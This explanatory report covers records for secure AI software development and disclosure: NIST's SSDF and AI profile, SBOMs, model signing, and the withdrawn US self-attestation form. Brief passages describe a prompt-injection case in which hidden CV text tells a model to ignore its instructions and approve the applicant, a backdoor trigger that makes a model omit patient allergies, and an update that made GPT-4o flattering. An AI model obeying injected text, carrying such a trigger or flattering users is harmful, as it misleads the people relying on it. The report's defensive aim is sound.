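# Secure Development and Vulnerability Disclosure for AI Software: The Records That Assurance Needs

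## Software records, vulnerabilities and disclosure: the basics

Secure software development means designing, building and maintaining software so that attackers find few ways to misuse it. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting the weaknesses that remain and telling the people they affect. Companies that make AI software commonly say they do both well. A hospital choosing a product, or a regulator examining one, cannot watch the engineers at work, so it has to rely on records such as plans, logs, signed files, correspondence and public notices.

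### Claims, records and assurance

When the maker of a password manager, an app that keeps a person's passwords behind one master password, announces that version 5.2 no longer lets a thief skip the master password, it is making a claim. The maker may also hold records, which are dated documents, log entries or signed files that show what someone did. These could include a log entry for the code change, the result of a test that tries the old attack on the new version, and a signed copy of version 5.2. Assurance is justified confidence, held by someone other than the developer, that a claim about a system's security is true. An employer that issues the app to its staff would gain some assurance by running the test itself on the signed copy, and much less by reading the announcement.

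The US standards agency NIST calls a record an artifact. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) supplements the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's list of secure-development practices. It defines an artifact as a piece of evidence, and evidence as grounds for belief or disbelief. By that definition, a test log full of failures is as much a record as one that shows none.

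A record also has to be tied to the right product. Software makers do this with version numbers and hashes, which are short strings computed from a file that change whenever the file does. These identifiers let someone check later whether the product they have is the one the claim was about, but they do not make the product secure, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. If the employer's staff still run version 5.1, even a perfect test of version 5.2 is no use to them.

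Some records exist before anyone finds a vulnerability. A threat model is a written account of what the developer protects, from whom, by what means and on what assumptions. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of code, data or a model. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of software, so a buyer can check whether it contains a library with a known problem. A self-attestation is a developer's signed statement that it follows certain practices. It makes the developer answerable for the statement but adds no evidence that the practices are followed. Hardware attestation is a cryptographic statement from a processor about which software it is running. Anyone relying on it still has to trust the processor and whoever set it up.

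### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to breach a system's security. The usual way to handle one is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows after a fix or an agreed time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into six phases, from discovery to deployment.

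Suppose a researcher discovers that the password manager opens without its master password if someone turns the phone's clock back. The researcher writes down the steps and perhaps builds a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the weakness is real. At this point, only the researcher has a record of the weakness.

The researcher next reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor. The vendor's disclosure policy, if it has one, states publicly how to report vulnerabilities, which ones the vendor accepts and what it promises reporters. The fullest current advice on such policies is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It recommends a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal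 action against researchers who test in good faith under the vendor's rules. It also recommends replying within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keeping the reporting channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or leak it. Both sides keep dated copies of the report and the reply, so the researcher can later prove when the vendor knew. The vulnerability is under embargo from the report until publication, meaning the parties keep it private.

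The vendor then triages the report by checking whether the weakness is real, whether someone has already reported it and how much harm it could do. It records a severity rating, a decision and, if the vendor is careful, a reason in an internal ticket. Outsiders rarely see the ticket, so they can't easily spot a mistaken rejection. AI tools have made triage harder by increasing the number of reports. At a July 2026 forum whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings, and described the workload as difficult to sustain.

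If the report proves valid, developers write a fix, test it and release a new version. In ordinary software this step leaves the best technical record, because the code repository shows which lines changed, when, and often who approved the change. CISA advises vendors to let the researcher check the fix and to search the product for other weaknesses of the same class. AI now writes some of these fixes. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human modification, though people still reviewed them. An outsider would want to see a record of that review.

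The vulnerability also gets its own public catalogue number, called a CVE identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228. The issuer is often the vendor. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), an entry must name at least one product that is or may be affected, identify the type of vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to a public reference. The issuer must publish the entry within 72 hours of disclosing the number. An entry establishes that a vulnerability exists and gives everyone the same name for it, but an organisation cannot tell from the entry whether to deal with that vulnerability first.

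Around the same time, the vendor publishes a security advisory, a public notice that names the vulnerability, its severity, the affected versions and the fix. CISA recommends that the advisory also include the root cause, any signs of exploitation and credit to the researcher, and that it be readable without a login. Some vendors publish no advisory and release a silent fix, a new version whose release notes don't mention the vulnerability. Users then have less reason to update quickly, and fewer of them install the new version.

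Installation comes last in CERT/CC's sequence. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which covers cases the agency coordinates itself, allows the opposite order: where possible, users get time to obtain, test and apply the fix before the public is told. This is feasible when a few hundred hospitals use the same medical device, but hardly feasible for an app with millions of users. If a vendor does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to reach it, even if there is no fix. The records of installation are update logs and inventories scattered across users' own machines. Many people can therefore still be running the old version even when the advisory is flawless.

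### What changes with AI

The password manager's behaviour comes entirely from code that one person wrote and another can read. The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, also depends on model weights, which are numbers learned in training, often billions of them. An engineer can compare two sets of weights number by number and learn very little about why one model refuses a request that the other grants. Booth and colleagues describe the line between code and data as blurred, and warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly.

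This weakens the records as well. Booth and colleagues write that ordinary version control suits the code that defines a model's structure, but the weights exist only after training, and developers struggle to track everything that went into them. They advise developers to document which parts the secure-development practices fail to cover. Few developers will probably want to publish a list of these gaps, but a buyer might learn more from it than from the rest of the file.

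Fixing a model also differs from fixing conventional software. Developers cannot correct a model's behaviour by editing one line of code. To change the weights, they have to train the model further and then test it again, because training that removes one fault can introduce another. Retraining a large model from scratch also takes a great deal of computing. It is often easier to change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the filters on its inputs and outputs, or the tools it may use. These changes can work well, but they leave the underlying tendency in the weights.

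A model can answer the same prompt differently, even on a setting that should always pick the most likely next word. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times on that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the machine adds up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sums and occasionally change which word the model picks.

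With modified software, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The modified software was slower: in a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42. So a vendor can get repeatable answers if it accepts slower processing. Without repeatability, a researcher's proof of concept may fail when the vendor first tries it, and one failed attack after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. A useful record of a behavioural test has to include the settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. It should probably include the hardware too, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors can also change a model's answers.

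The hardest change for record-keeping is that most people use AI as a hosted service, which runs on the vendor's servers, so they never receive or install a version. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model noticeably flattering, and the company reversed the change within four days. The model kept the same name throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis note that researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. An auditor who certifies a hosted model likewise cannot know a month later whether the certification still applies.

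OpenAI offers dated model names, which researchers widely treat as fixed versions. Ristea and Mavroudis tested them between March and May 2026 using a "fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. They sent identical requests from one account and collected 69,600 fingerprints across six model names. Even the most stable name, a snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI has never documented exactly what the fingerprint means, and a new value may reflect only different hardware. The count therefore does not measure how often the model's behaviour changed, but it does show that a dated name specifies much less than a version number would. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

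Outsiders can partly make up for this by watching a service's outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that detects changes as small as a single step of extra training, using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Only 23% of the working services reached through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return those probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that uses only the text of the answers to look for providers that quietly send some requests to a cheaper model. Neither method would show whether a particular vulnerability is gone. Hardware attestation could tie each answer to a known configuration, but only if the vendor builds it in.

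### Bugs in the software and weaknesses in the model

AI products contain a lot of ordinary code, which has the same kinds of bugs as other software. If a chat service mixes up two users' sessions and shows one person's conversation to the other, the fault is in the session code. A programmer can find the faulty lines, correct them and write a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The usual disclosure sequence works well for such bugs.

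A weakness in a model's behaviour may not be fixable in the way an ordinary software bug is. One example is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line of text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so. Programmers solved a similar problem in database software by strictly separating commands from data, but a language model has no such separation because it treats everything it receives as text to continue. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixable, and advises designers to limit what a model can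 do if an attack succeeds. The record for the session bug could say "fixed in version 5.2", but an honest record for prompt injection would give the remaining risk and the limits around it.

People disagree about whether weaknesses of this kind belong in the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model which follows a malicious prompt is working as designed, so any identifier should go to the application that exposed the model. It allows one possible exception, for a model that an attacker has sabotaged through its training data, because the damage is then in one identifiable set of weights. NVIDIA supplies AI software, so it has a stake in the answer. The CVE Program rules are looser than NVIDIA's argument suggests. They define vulnerabilities to include "conditions or behaviors" that allow a breach of even an implicit security policy,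 forbid issuers to decide on the type of technology alone, and favour assigning an identifier in unclear cases. But NVIDIA has a practical point that an identifier is of little help if it only restates a weakness that all such models share. Some researchers avoid the dispute by using the broader term "flaw" for any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety or security policy.

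### Three audiences and four questions

Much of the information that helps an honest person check a product would also help someone attack it, so it matters who can see each record. Anyone, including attackers, can read advisories, CVE entries and disclosure policies. Customers and auditors who have agreed to confidentiality may see test reports or detailed designs. Regulators can demand documents by law, and the public may then learn only the regulator's conclusion. A single vulnerability can produce records for more than one audience. For example, the CVE Program rules require vendors that issue CVE numbers to publish basic vulnerability information openly, but let them keep further detail under stricter terms.

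The same four questions apply to each of the following cases: what the record contains, who can check it, what even a careful reader cannot learn from it, and what the developer published or withheld.

The password manager's advisory contains the affected versions, the severity and the fix. Anyone can read it and compare version numbers, and a skilled reader with the app can test the new version. The advisory cannot show that the fix is complete or that users have installed it. The maker published enough for people to act on, but withheld its triage notes and the researcher's proof of concept.

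## NIST's secure development profile for AI models

A developer that wants others to be able to check its work must first decide which records to keep. In the United States, the usual starting point is NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022). It describes practices by their outcomes and leaves the choice of tools open, so a two-person company and a bank can use the same list. The US government later based a self-attestation form for its software suppliers on the framework. In July 2024, NIST supplemented it with a profile for AI models, SP 800-218A (Booth et al., 2024). Both documents list tasks rather than records to keep, but nearly every task leaves a record if done properly.

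### The four groups, and what the profile adds

The SSDF has four groups of practices. *Prepare the Organization* (PO) covers roles, training, tools and developers' machines. *Protect the Software* (PS) covers preventing tampering and theft, and archiving releases. *Produce Well-Secured Software* (PW) covers design, coding and testing. *Respond to Vulnerabilities* (RV) covers finding and fixing the weaknesses that remain after release and identifying their causes. Each practice consists of numbered tasks. PW.8.2, for example, belongs to the eighth PW practice and covers security tests and their results. A buyer will learn more by asking a vendor for its PW.8.2 records than by asking whether the product is secure.

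The profile keeps this structure but widens existing tasks to cover AI, so that secure storage of code also includes model weights and reward models, which score another model's answers during training. It also adds tasks that ordinary software does not need, such as checking training data for poisoning (deliberate sabotage). Booth and colleagues label each addition as a recommendation (developers should do it), a consideration (they should think about doing it) or a note. Tracking where a model and its components came from is a recommendation, but disclosing the origin of the training data is only a consideration, so a developer can follow every recommendation on provenance without disclosing its data sources.

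Booth and colleagues wrote for companies that train models, companies that build products on those models, and organisations that buy the products. For example, one company might train a language model, another might turn it into an assistant that drafts clinic letters, and a hospital might buy the assistant. Booth and colleagues suggest that the parties sign an agreement on who will do each task and how each party will attest to its share. Without an agreement, each of the two companies could assume that the other had tested the model for hidden sabotage.

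The profile covers model development, from gathering data through training and testing to building the model into other software. It does not cover deployment, operation or most data governance, which makes it much less useful for hosted services. A vendor could do everything in the profile and still have no log of which model its service was running on a given day, or of who changed the system prompt.

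The profile also makes no distinction between human-written and AI-generated code, because Booth and colleagues assume that developers should check all of it before use. That is a sensible security rule, but an auditor who wants to know how much of a product's code no human has read will need another source.

### Turning the tasks into records

NIST gives each task a priority of high, medium or low, and developers may change these priorities to suit their own risks. A high priority means the task is critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. The tasks and priorities below come from the profile. The other two columns are an interpretation, because the profile covers what to do but mostly leaves out how to do it or prove it was done.

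| Task and priority | A good record | An empty record |
|---|---|---|
| PO.3.3: artifacts as evidence (medium) | Logs that the development tools write automatically, with dates, the responsible account and a retention period | A policy stating that the company "maintains appropriate evidence" |
| PS.1.3: protection of weights (high) | A list of the people and programs that can reach the weights, a log of each access, regular hash checks and the follow-up to each alert | A statement that the weights are encrypted |
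| PS.2.1: hashes and signatures (medium) | A hash or signature for every file in the release, the signer's identity and instructions for checking | One hash on the download page, where anyone able to swap the file could swap the hash too |
| PS.3.1: archives (low) | The released weights, training code, settings and data-processing steps, with the reasons for choosing the model | A folder that holds only the latest weights |
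| PS.3.2: provenance (medium) | The base model, libraries, frameworks and pipelines by version and hash, with every gap marked | "Trained on a diverse mix of public data" |
| PW.1.1: threat modelling (high) | Threats specific to this model, a response to each one and the date of the last revision | A list of AI risks that would suit any product |
| PW.3: integrity of training data (high for checking the data, medium for tracking its origin) | The source and hash of each dataset, the checks for poisoning, what they removed, and a list of data with no known source | "All data passed our quality checks" |
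| PW.8.2: test results (high) | The version, settings, number of attempts, failures and follow-up, with new results after each retraining | A pass mark with no version number |
| RV.1.3: disclosure policy (medium) | A policy that defines which model weaknesses count as vulnerabilities, where to report them and who handles the reports | A policy for the company's website, with no mention of models |
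| RV.2.2: rollback criteria (high) | Thresholds set in advance, a named person who decides, and an earlier version that staff have tested | "We will take appropriate action" |
| RV.3: root causes (medium) | The cause, the evidence for it, a search for similar weaknesses and the resulting change in the process | A ticket closed with the word "fixed" |

The high-priority tasks in the table mostly make the model more secure, while the medium- and low-priority tasks mostly help others confirm that it is secure. A developer short of time will sensibly do the testing first and leave hashes, archives and provenance for later, so the evidence useful to buyers comes last.

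The low priority for archives also weakens a later item in the profile. Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the training data after the fact can help to find the root cause of a vulnerability. This only works if the developer kept the data, and the profile lists keeping it only as a consideration. A company that deletes its datasets to save on storage may be unable to find the cause of vulnerabilities discovered later.

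In PW.8.2, Booth and colleagues recommend retesting a model when developers retrain it or add new data sources. They don't list changes to the system prompt or filters, which vendors often make instead to address a weakness. A vendor that took the wording literally could install a new filter without running any tests. It would be better to retest after every change that can alter the product's answers.

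Rolling back a model also needs more care than the short wording of RV.2.2 suggests. Booth and colleagues want developers to decide in advance when they would stop using a model and when they would return to an earlier one, and to account for the time and expense of rebuilding. An earlier model may have weaknesses that the current one no longer has, so the record should list any that rolling back would reintroduce.

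Most of these records never leave the company. An intruder could use the access logs for the weights to choose which accounts to attack, so realistically only an auditor who has agreed to confidentiality would see them. The auditor sees only what the system logged and would miss a theft through an unmonitored backup. For the other records, *Secure by Design v1.1*, a guide that the security organisations CIS and SAFECode (2026) published in July, matches practices based on the SSDF with the development artifacts that can demonstrate them.

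### Bills of materials for AI

Task PS.3.2 includes the SBOM as one way to share provenance with buyers. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced US guidance from 2021. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026), the new guidance adds ten data fields, including a hash for each component and a signature from whoever compiled the list. It also covers all components, including the libraries that other libraries depend on, whereas the 2021 guidance required only top-level components.

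An SBOM should now also distinguish information the supplier lacks from information it is withholding. The difference matters a lot to a buyer, because an auditor might still get to see a component's origin in confidence if the supplier is withholding it, but not if the supplier does not know it.

CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recounts. Three years later, the minimum elements apply to AI systems but include no fields specific to them. For those fields, CISA refers readers to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's May 2026 guidance. *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes the guidance's seven clusters of information: metadata, system properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties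 and performance indicators. The model cluster includes a name, version, licence, hash and training details. The dataset cluster covers where the data came from, possible biases, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material. These fields supplement the ordinary SBOM rather than replace it, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out.

If researchers discover sabotage in a popular open model, a hospital with SBOMs for all its AI products can search the SBOMs for the model's name and hash, and may know within minutes which products contain it. The hash will match only where a supplier used the model unchanged. If a supplier trained the model further, the hospital depends on that supplier having recorded the model's ancestry in the SBOM. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, which argues for releasing weights, concedes that modified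 versions can be hard to trace.

Hosted services fit the SBOM scheme poorly because they change constantly and because the builder and the operator, which may be different companies, share responsibility for them. Producing a new SBOM for every change could create too much paperwork for both. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that CISA and its partners suggest automated snapshots and may add fields for cloud software later. According to the same article, the new signature field lets a recipient confirm that an SBOM is genuine and unaltered, but fully verifying its contents goes beyond the minimum elements. A signed SBOM can therefore still lack a library that its author forgot to list.

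### Build provenance and model signing

An SBOM lists what is in a product, while build provenance records how it was built. Booth and colleagues mention Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification for build provenance. Under SLSA, each release comes with a statement that gives the hash of the finished product, the inputs and settings used to build it, and the identity of the build platform, which is the service that turns source code into a working program.

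The specification grades how hard the statement is to fake. At build level 1, the statement only has to exist, so a dishonest developer could write it by hand. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the people whose software it builds.

Training a model is similar to building software. It takes datasets, code, settings and often a base model as inputs, and produces a set of weights. An outsider can sometimes confirm a provenance statement for ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing hashes. This is harder for a large model because repeating the training could cost millions of dollars, and the rounding effects that make a model's answers vary can also change its weights from one run to the next. Outsiders therefore mostly have to trust whoever ran the training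 platform.

To sign a model, a developer uses a tool to compute a hash of every file in it, then signs the list of hashes with a private key. The recipient computes the hashes again, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed even one byte in any file, verification fails.

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the key approved these exact files. Checking it would reveal whether an attacker had replaced the model on a download site. But the signature would still be valid if an attacker had signed the files with a stolen key, or had sabotaged the training data before the developer signed the model. A signature also doesn't show that the developer tested the model or that the files are safe to open. Some model file formats can run code as soon as a user loads them, and signing a file doesn't stop malicious code in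 it from running. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider safer formats.

Signatures don't show whether a version is current, either. Last year's vulnerable model still has a valid signature, so an attacker could pass it off as the latest release to anyone who checks only the signature. Users of a hosted service have no files to check, so they would need something like hardware attestation instead.

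### A fine-tuned model with unknown base data

Suppose the company behind the clinic-letter assistant starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 20,000 old letters. The base model's publisher released the weights under an open licence but never disclosed the training data.

The company can document its own work thoroughly. It can record the hash of the base weights on the day it downloads them and check the publisher's signature. It can record where the letters came from, who permitted their use and how it checked them for tampering. It can archive the training code and settings, test the model before and after fine-tuning, and sign the result. Even excellent records of this work would not cover the enormous body of text from which the base model learned most of what it does.

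Task PW.3.2 deals with this gap by having developers document which data have no known provenance. An accurate entry would read, "Base model training data: origin unknown to us, not disclosed by the publisher." The company should mark this information as unknown in its SBOM, because it is not withholding anything. The publisher presumably does know the origin and would have to mark it as withheld in its own SBOM, so a hospital comparing the two entries would learn that it should ask the publisher.

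In July 2026, CISA published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), the guide advises organisations to treat an open model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, and to manage its risks more strictly, if information about its training data and training process is unavailable. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes CISA's reason, which is that open-source licences for AI do not require enough transparency for users to judge whether the software is trustworthy. Reviewers cannot read a model's weights the way they read ordinary open-source code.

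Someone may have planted text in the base data to teach the model a hidden behavior. The model might draft letters normally until a certain phrase appears, and then leave out the patient's allergies. The company's tests would catch this only if they included the phrase. Fine-tuning might weaken the behavior or leave it intact, and the company could hardly tell which without knowing what to look for. Testing is still worth doing, and Booth and colleagues recommend scanning and thoroughly testing any acquired model before use, but a clean result isn't evidence that the data is clean.

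The hospital therefore has to limit the damage a bad model could do. A doctor could read every letter before it goes out, and the hospital could keep the assistant off its other systems. Booth and colleagues also suggest considering how to stop using a model at any time and carry on by other means. For the hospital, that could simply mean making sure staff can still write the letters themselves.

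The hospital also can't easily confirm that the company used the base model it named. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new file has an entirely different hash from the original. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base file as it is and store the changes in a separate file, called an adapter. If the company ships the model this way, the hospital can compare the base file's hash with the publisher's. Otherwise, the hospital has to rely on the company's build provenance.

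The company does know exactly where the letters came from, but it can't show them to anyone because they contain patients' medical details. The weights need care too, partly because a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who already have access to that data. The company could reasonably publish the number of letters, the years they cover and how it removed names, while keeping the letters private and giving the weights only to the hospital.

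### What following the profile means

NIST says developers should not treat the profile as a checklist, but should choose the tasks that fit their own risks, costs and circumstances, and adapt or leave out the others. This flexibility makes sense, since a firm that fine-tunes one small model does not face the same risks as a laboratory that trains the largest ones. But it also means two companies can both truthfully claim to follow SP 800-218A after doing quite different things. Before relying on such a claim, a buyer should ask which tasks the company left out and why.

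Booth and colleagues ask developers to keep a list of uncovered parts, which would answer part of the question. The clinic-letter company's list would start with the base model's training data and might also include some early cleaning of the letters that an employee did by hand and nobody recorded.

The profile is also limited to cybersecurity. A model with perfect records for every task in the table could still infringe copyright or produce unfair results for some patients. NIST refers readers to its other publications for these risks.

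### The draft of SSDF 1.2

NIST is revising the underlying framework. In December 2025 it published a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), in response to an executive order on secure software. NIST planned to issue the final version by 31 March 2026 but appears not to have done so. Its *Secure Software Development Framework* project page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as the final one, and no announcement of a newer final version seems to have followed.

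The draft adds two practices. One, PO.6, covers continuous improvement of the development process. Its tasks include periodically reviewing past decisions about vulnerabilities, especially decisions to rely on some other protection instead of issuing an update. AI vendors often make such decisions because a filter costs less than retraining. A dated review would show whether anyone later checked that the filter still worked.

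PS.4 covers reliable updates, including testing each release in conditions like the customer's, releasing it to a few users first, and being able to return to the previous version. The draft also suggests blocking unauthorised returns to versions with known vulnerabilities, which would stop the attack with last year's signed model. Under the draft, customers would preferably control when updates happen. Vendors of hosted AI rarely offer that much control. To follow PS.4 closely, they would have to keep older models running for customers who were not ready to switch.

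Under PW.1.1, the draft also suggests that developers could share their threat models with customers under controlled disclosure, so that customers can make better decisions about their own risks. In version 1.2 this is an example and, like all the framework's examples, optional.

The two new practices don't cover weights or training data, so AI developers would still need the profile. A record that cites "PW.3" should also name the document, because PW.3 in the AI profile is the integrity of training data, while in the SSDF itself it is the old number of a practice on third-party software that NIST has since moved to PW.4.

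### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

British and European guidance is more specific about some of the same records. The European standards body ETSI based its standard EN 304 223 on the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Both have 13 principles, including one on documenting data, models and prompts.

Under that principle, developers keep an audit trail of a system's design and maintenance plans, and they release hashes for the model components they share. If they train on public data, they document how they obtained it. For text collected from the web, the record should include each page's address and the date it was collected. A developer that later learns a page was poisoned can then check whether it copied the page while the planted text was there. NIST's wording is to track provenance "when known", which would let the same developer record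 only the name of the dataset.

The British code and the European standard also cover deployment, maintenance and the end of a system's life, which the NIST profile leaves out. Both call for a log of changes to system prompts and other settings, so a vendor with no record of who changed a prompt would fall short. NIST's task is to have a vulnerability disclosure policy, whereas the code and the standard require developers to publish one.

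They are also stricter about poorly documented components. A company that chooses one has to be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protections. The clinic-letter company would have to explain why it picked a base model with undisclosed training data when others might have been available. Neither document gives a regulator the power to inspect that explanation, so a hospital that wants to read it should ask for it in the contract.

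## The US self-attestation form and its withdrawal

The US government buys enough software to set security terms that a single hospital may struggle to get into a contract. From 2022 until January 2026, it required agencies to obtain a signed statement of secure development from their software suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, traces the requirement to the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to software that many federal agencies used. In May 2021, President Biden ordered NIST to write guidance on secure development. He also ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, to make agencies follow it.

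In memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, OMB director Young (2022) told agencies to obtain a self-attestation before using third-party software that was new or had gone through a major version change. The rule covered firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services. Agencies had 270 days to collect statements for critical software and a year for the rest. The standard form took longer than that. OMB amended the memorandum in June 2023 (M-23-16), and the two agencies responsible for the form, CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), did not release it until 11 March 2024.

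### What the signer declared

The text of the form, in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), contains four declarations:

1. The company builds its software in secure environments. Among other things, it separates its development systems, logs and audits access to them, uses multi-factor authentication and encrypts credentials.
2. It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code and third-party components trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
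3. It maintains provenance for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a process for dealing with what it finds, and runs a vulnerability disclosure programme.

An appendix links these declarations to tasks in the SSDF but omits threat modelling (PW.1.1), so a supplier could sign truthfully without having written a threat model.

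The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company had to sign the form. Earlier drafts had allowed only top executives to sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. The signer attested "to the best of my knowledge", but a wilfully false statement could be a federal crime. CISA estimated that the paperwork would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

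The rule covered hosted services. One signature also covered future versions of a named product until the supplier told the agency that its practices had changed, so a chief executive could sign in 2024 for code that engineers wrote in 2025. This was practical for a service that changes every day, but it meant that the attestation described the supplier's general practices and was not tied to any particular build.

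CISA released the form four months before NIST published its AI profile, and the form doesn't mention model weights or training data. If the company behind the clinic-letter assistant had signed it, the declarations would have covered the code the company wrote. The open base model would probably have counted as a third-party component, so the company would have had to manage its risks but would not have needed a separate attestation for it.

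### The records an agency could request

Under M-22-18, the signed form was the minimum, and an agency could also require the output of tools that check source code, an SBOM, or evidence that the supplier took part in a vulnerability disclosure programme. For critical products, it could require an independent assessment. A supplier could also submit such an assessment instead of signing the form, if the assessor was certified by FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, or approved by the agency. For higher-risk purchases, NIST suggested site visits and a review of more detailed technical records.

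A supplier that could not attest to every practice could list the practices it lacked, describe what it did instead and submit a plan for closing the gaps. If the agency found these documents satisfactory, it could keep using the software, though under CISA's later instructions it also had to request an extension or waiver from OMB.

Young told agencies not to post these lists of gaps online, and CISA's instructions set the same rule for independent assessments. Either record could help an attacker. Suppliers were free to publish the signed form itself, so outsiders could read the least informative record in the file but not the more useful ones.

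### The plan to check the statements

The Biden administration also came to doubt that a signed attestation was enough on its own. Executive Order 14144, published three days before Biden left office, notes that some suppliers committed to good practices and then left well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities unfixed (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, suppliers would send CISA machine-readable attestations, "high-level artifacts" as supporting evidence, and a list of their civilian agency customers.

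CISA would then check that every form was complete and continuously validate a sample of them against the artifacts. A supplier whose records fell short could respond before CISA reached a final conclusion. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results, naming the suppliers and software versions, and could refer failures to the Attorney General. The public would not have seen the artifacts, but it would have learned whether CISA had examined them and what it concluded.

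None of this could begin until procurement officials had changed the federal contracting rules, and under the order's timetable their review would have run until about mid-June 2025. President Trump removed the plan on 6 June, in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation’s Cybersecurity*. The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the plan unproven and burdensome "software accounting" that put compliance checklists ahead of real investment in security.

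M-22-18 remained in force after the June order, so for another seven months agencies had to collect statements that CISA no longer had a plan to validate. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) overstated the order's effect in saying that it removed the attestation requirement itself.

### Memorandum M-26-05

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, when its new director rescinded M-22-18 and M-23-16 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought repeated the fact sheet's complaint almost word for word. He added that the policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware.

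Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their risks. Almost everything else is optional. Agencies may keep using the attestation form, consult the SSDF, or write contracts that entitle them to a current SBOM on request. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, said after the change that it was unclear whether agencies would develop their own processes, or how quickly.

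According to a footnote in Vought's memorandum, an agency that wants an SBOM for a cloud platform should specify that the SBOM must describe the runtime production environment, meaning the systems that serve users. This matters for hosted AI. The clinic-letter company, for example, might test its assistant with one version of a library and run another in service. An SBOM of the test system would then lead the hospital to check for the wrong vulnerabilities.

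### Arguments over the signature

Supporters defend the signature mainly as a legal instrument. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told Cybersecurity Dive that the Biden administration intended it as a "backstop" that would make it easier to bring a claim against a vendor that failed in its obligations. A signed statement gives a government lawyer a date, a name and a specific declaration, so the lawyer doesn't have to argue about what the supplier implied in its marketing. The qualifiers "good-faith effort" and "to the greatest extent feasible" weaken this advantage because they make it easier for a supplier to argue that it did enough.

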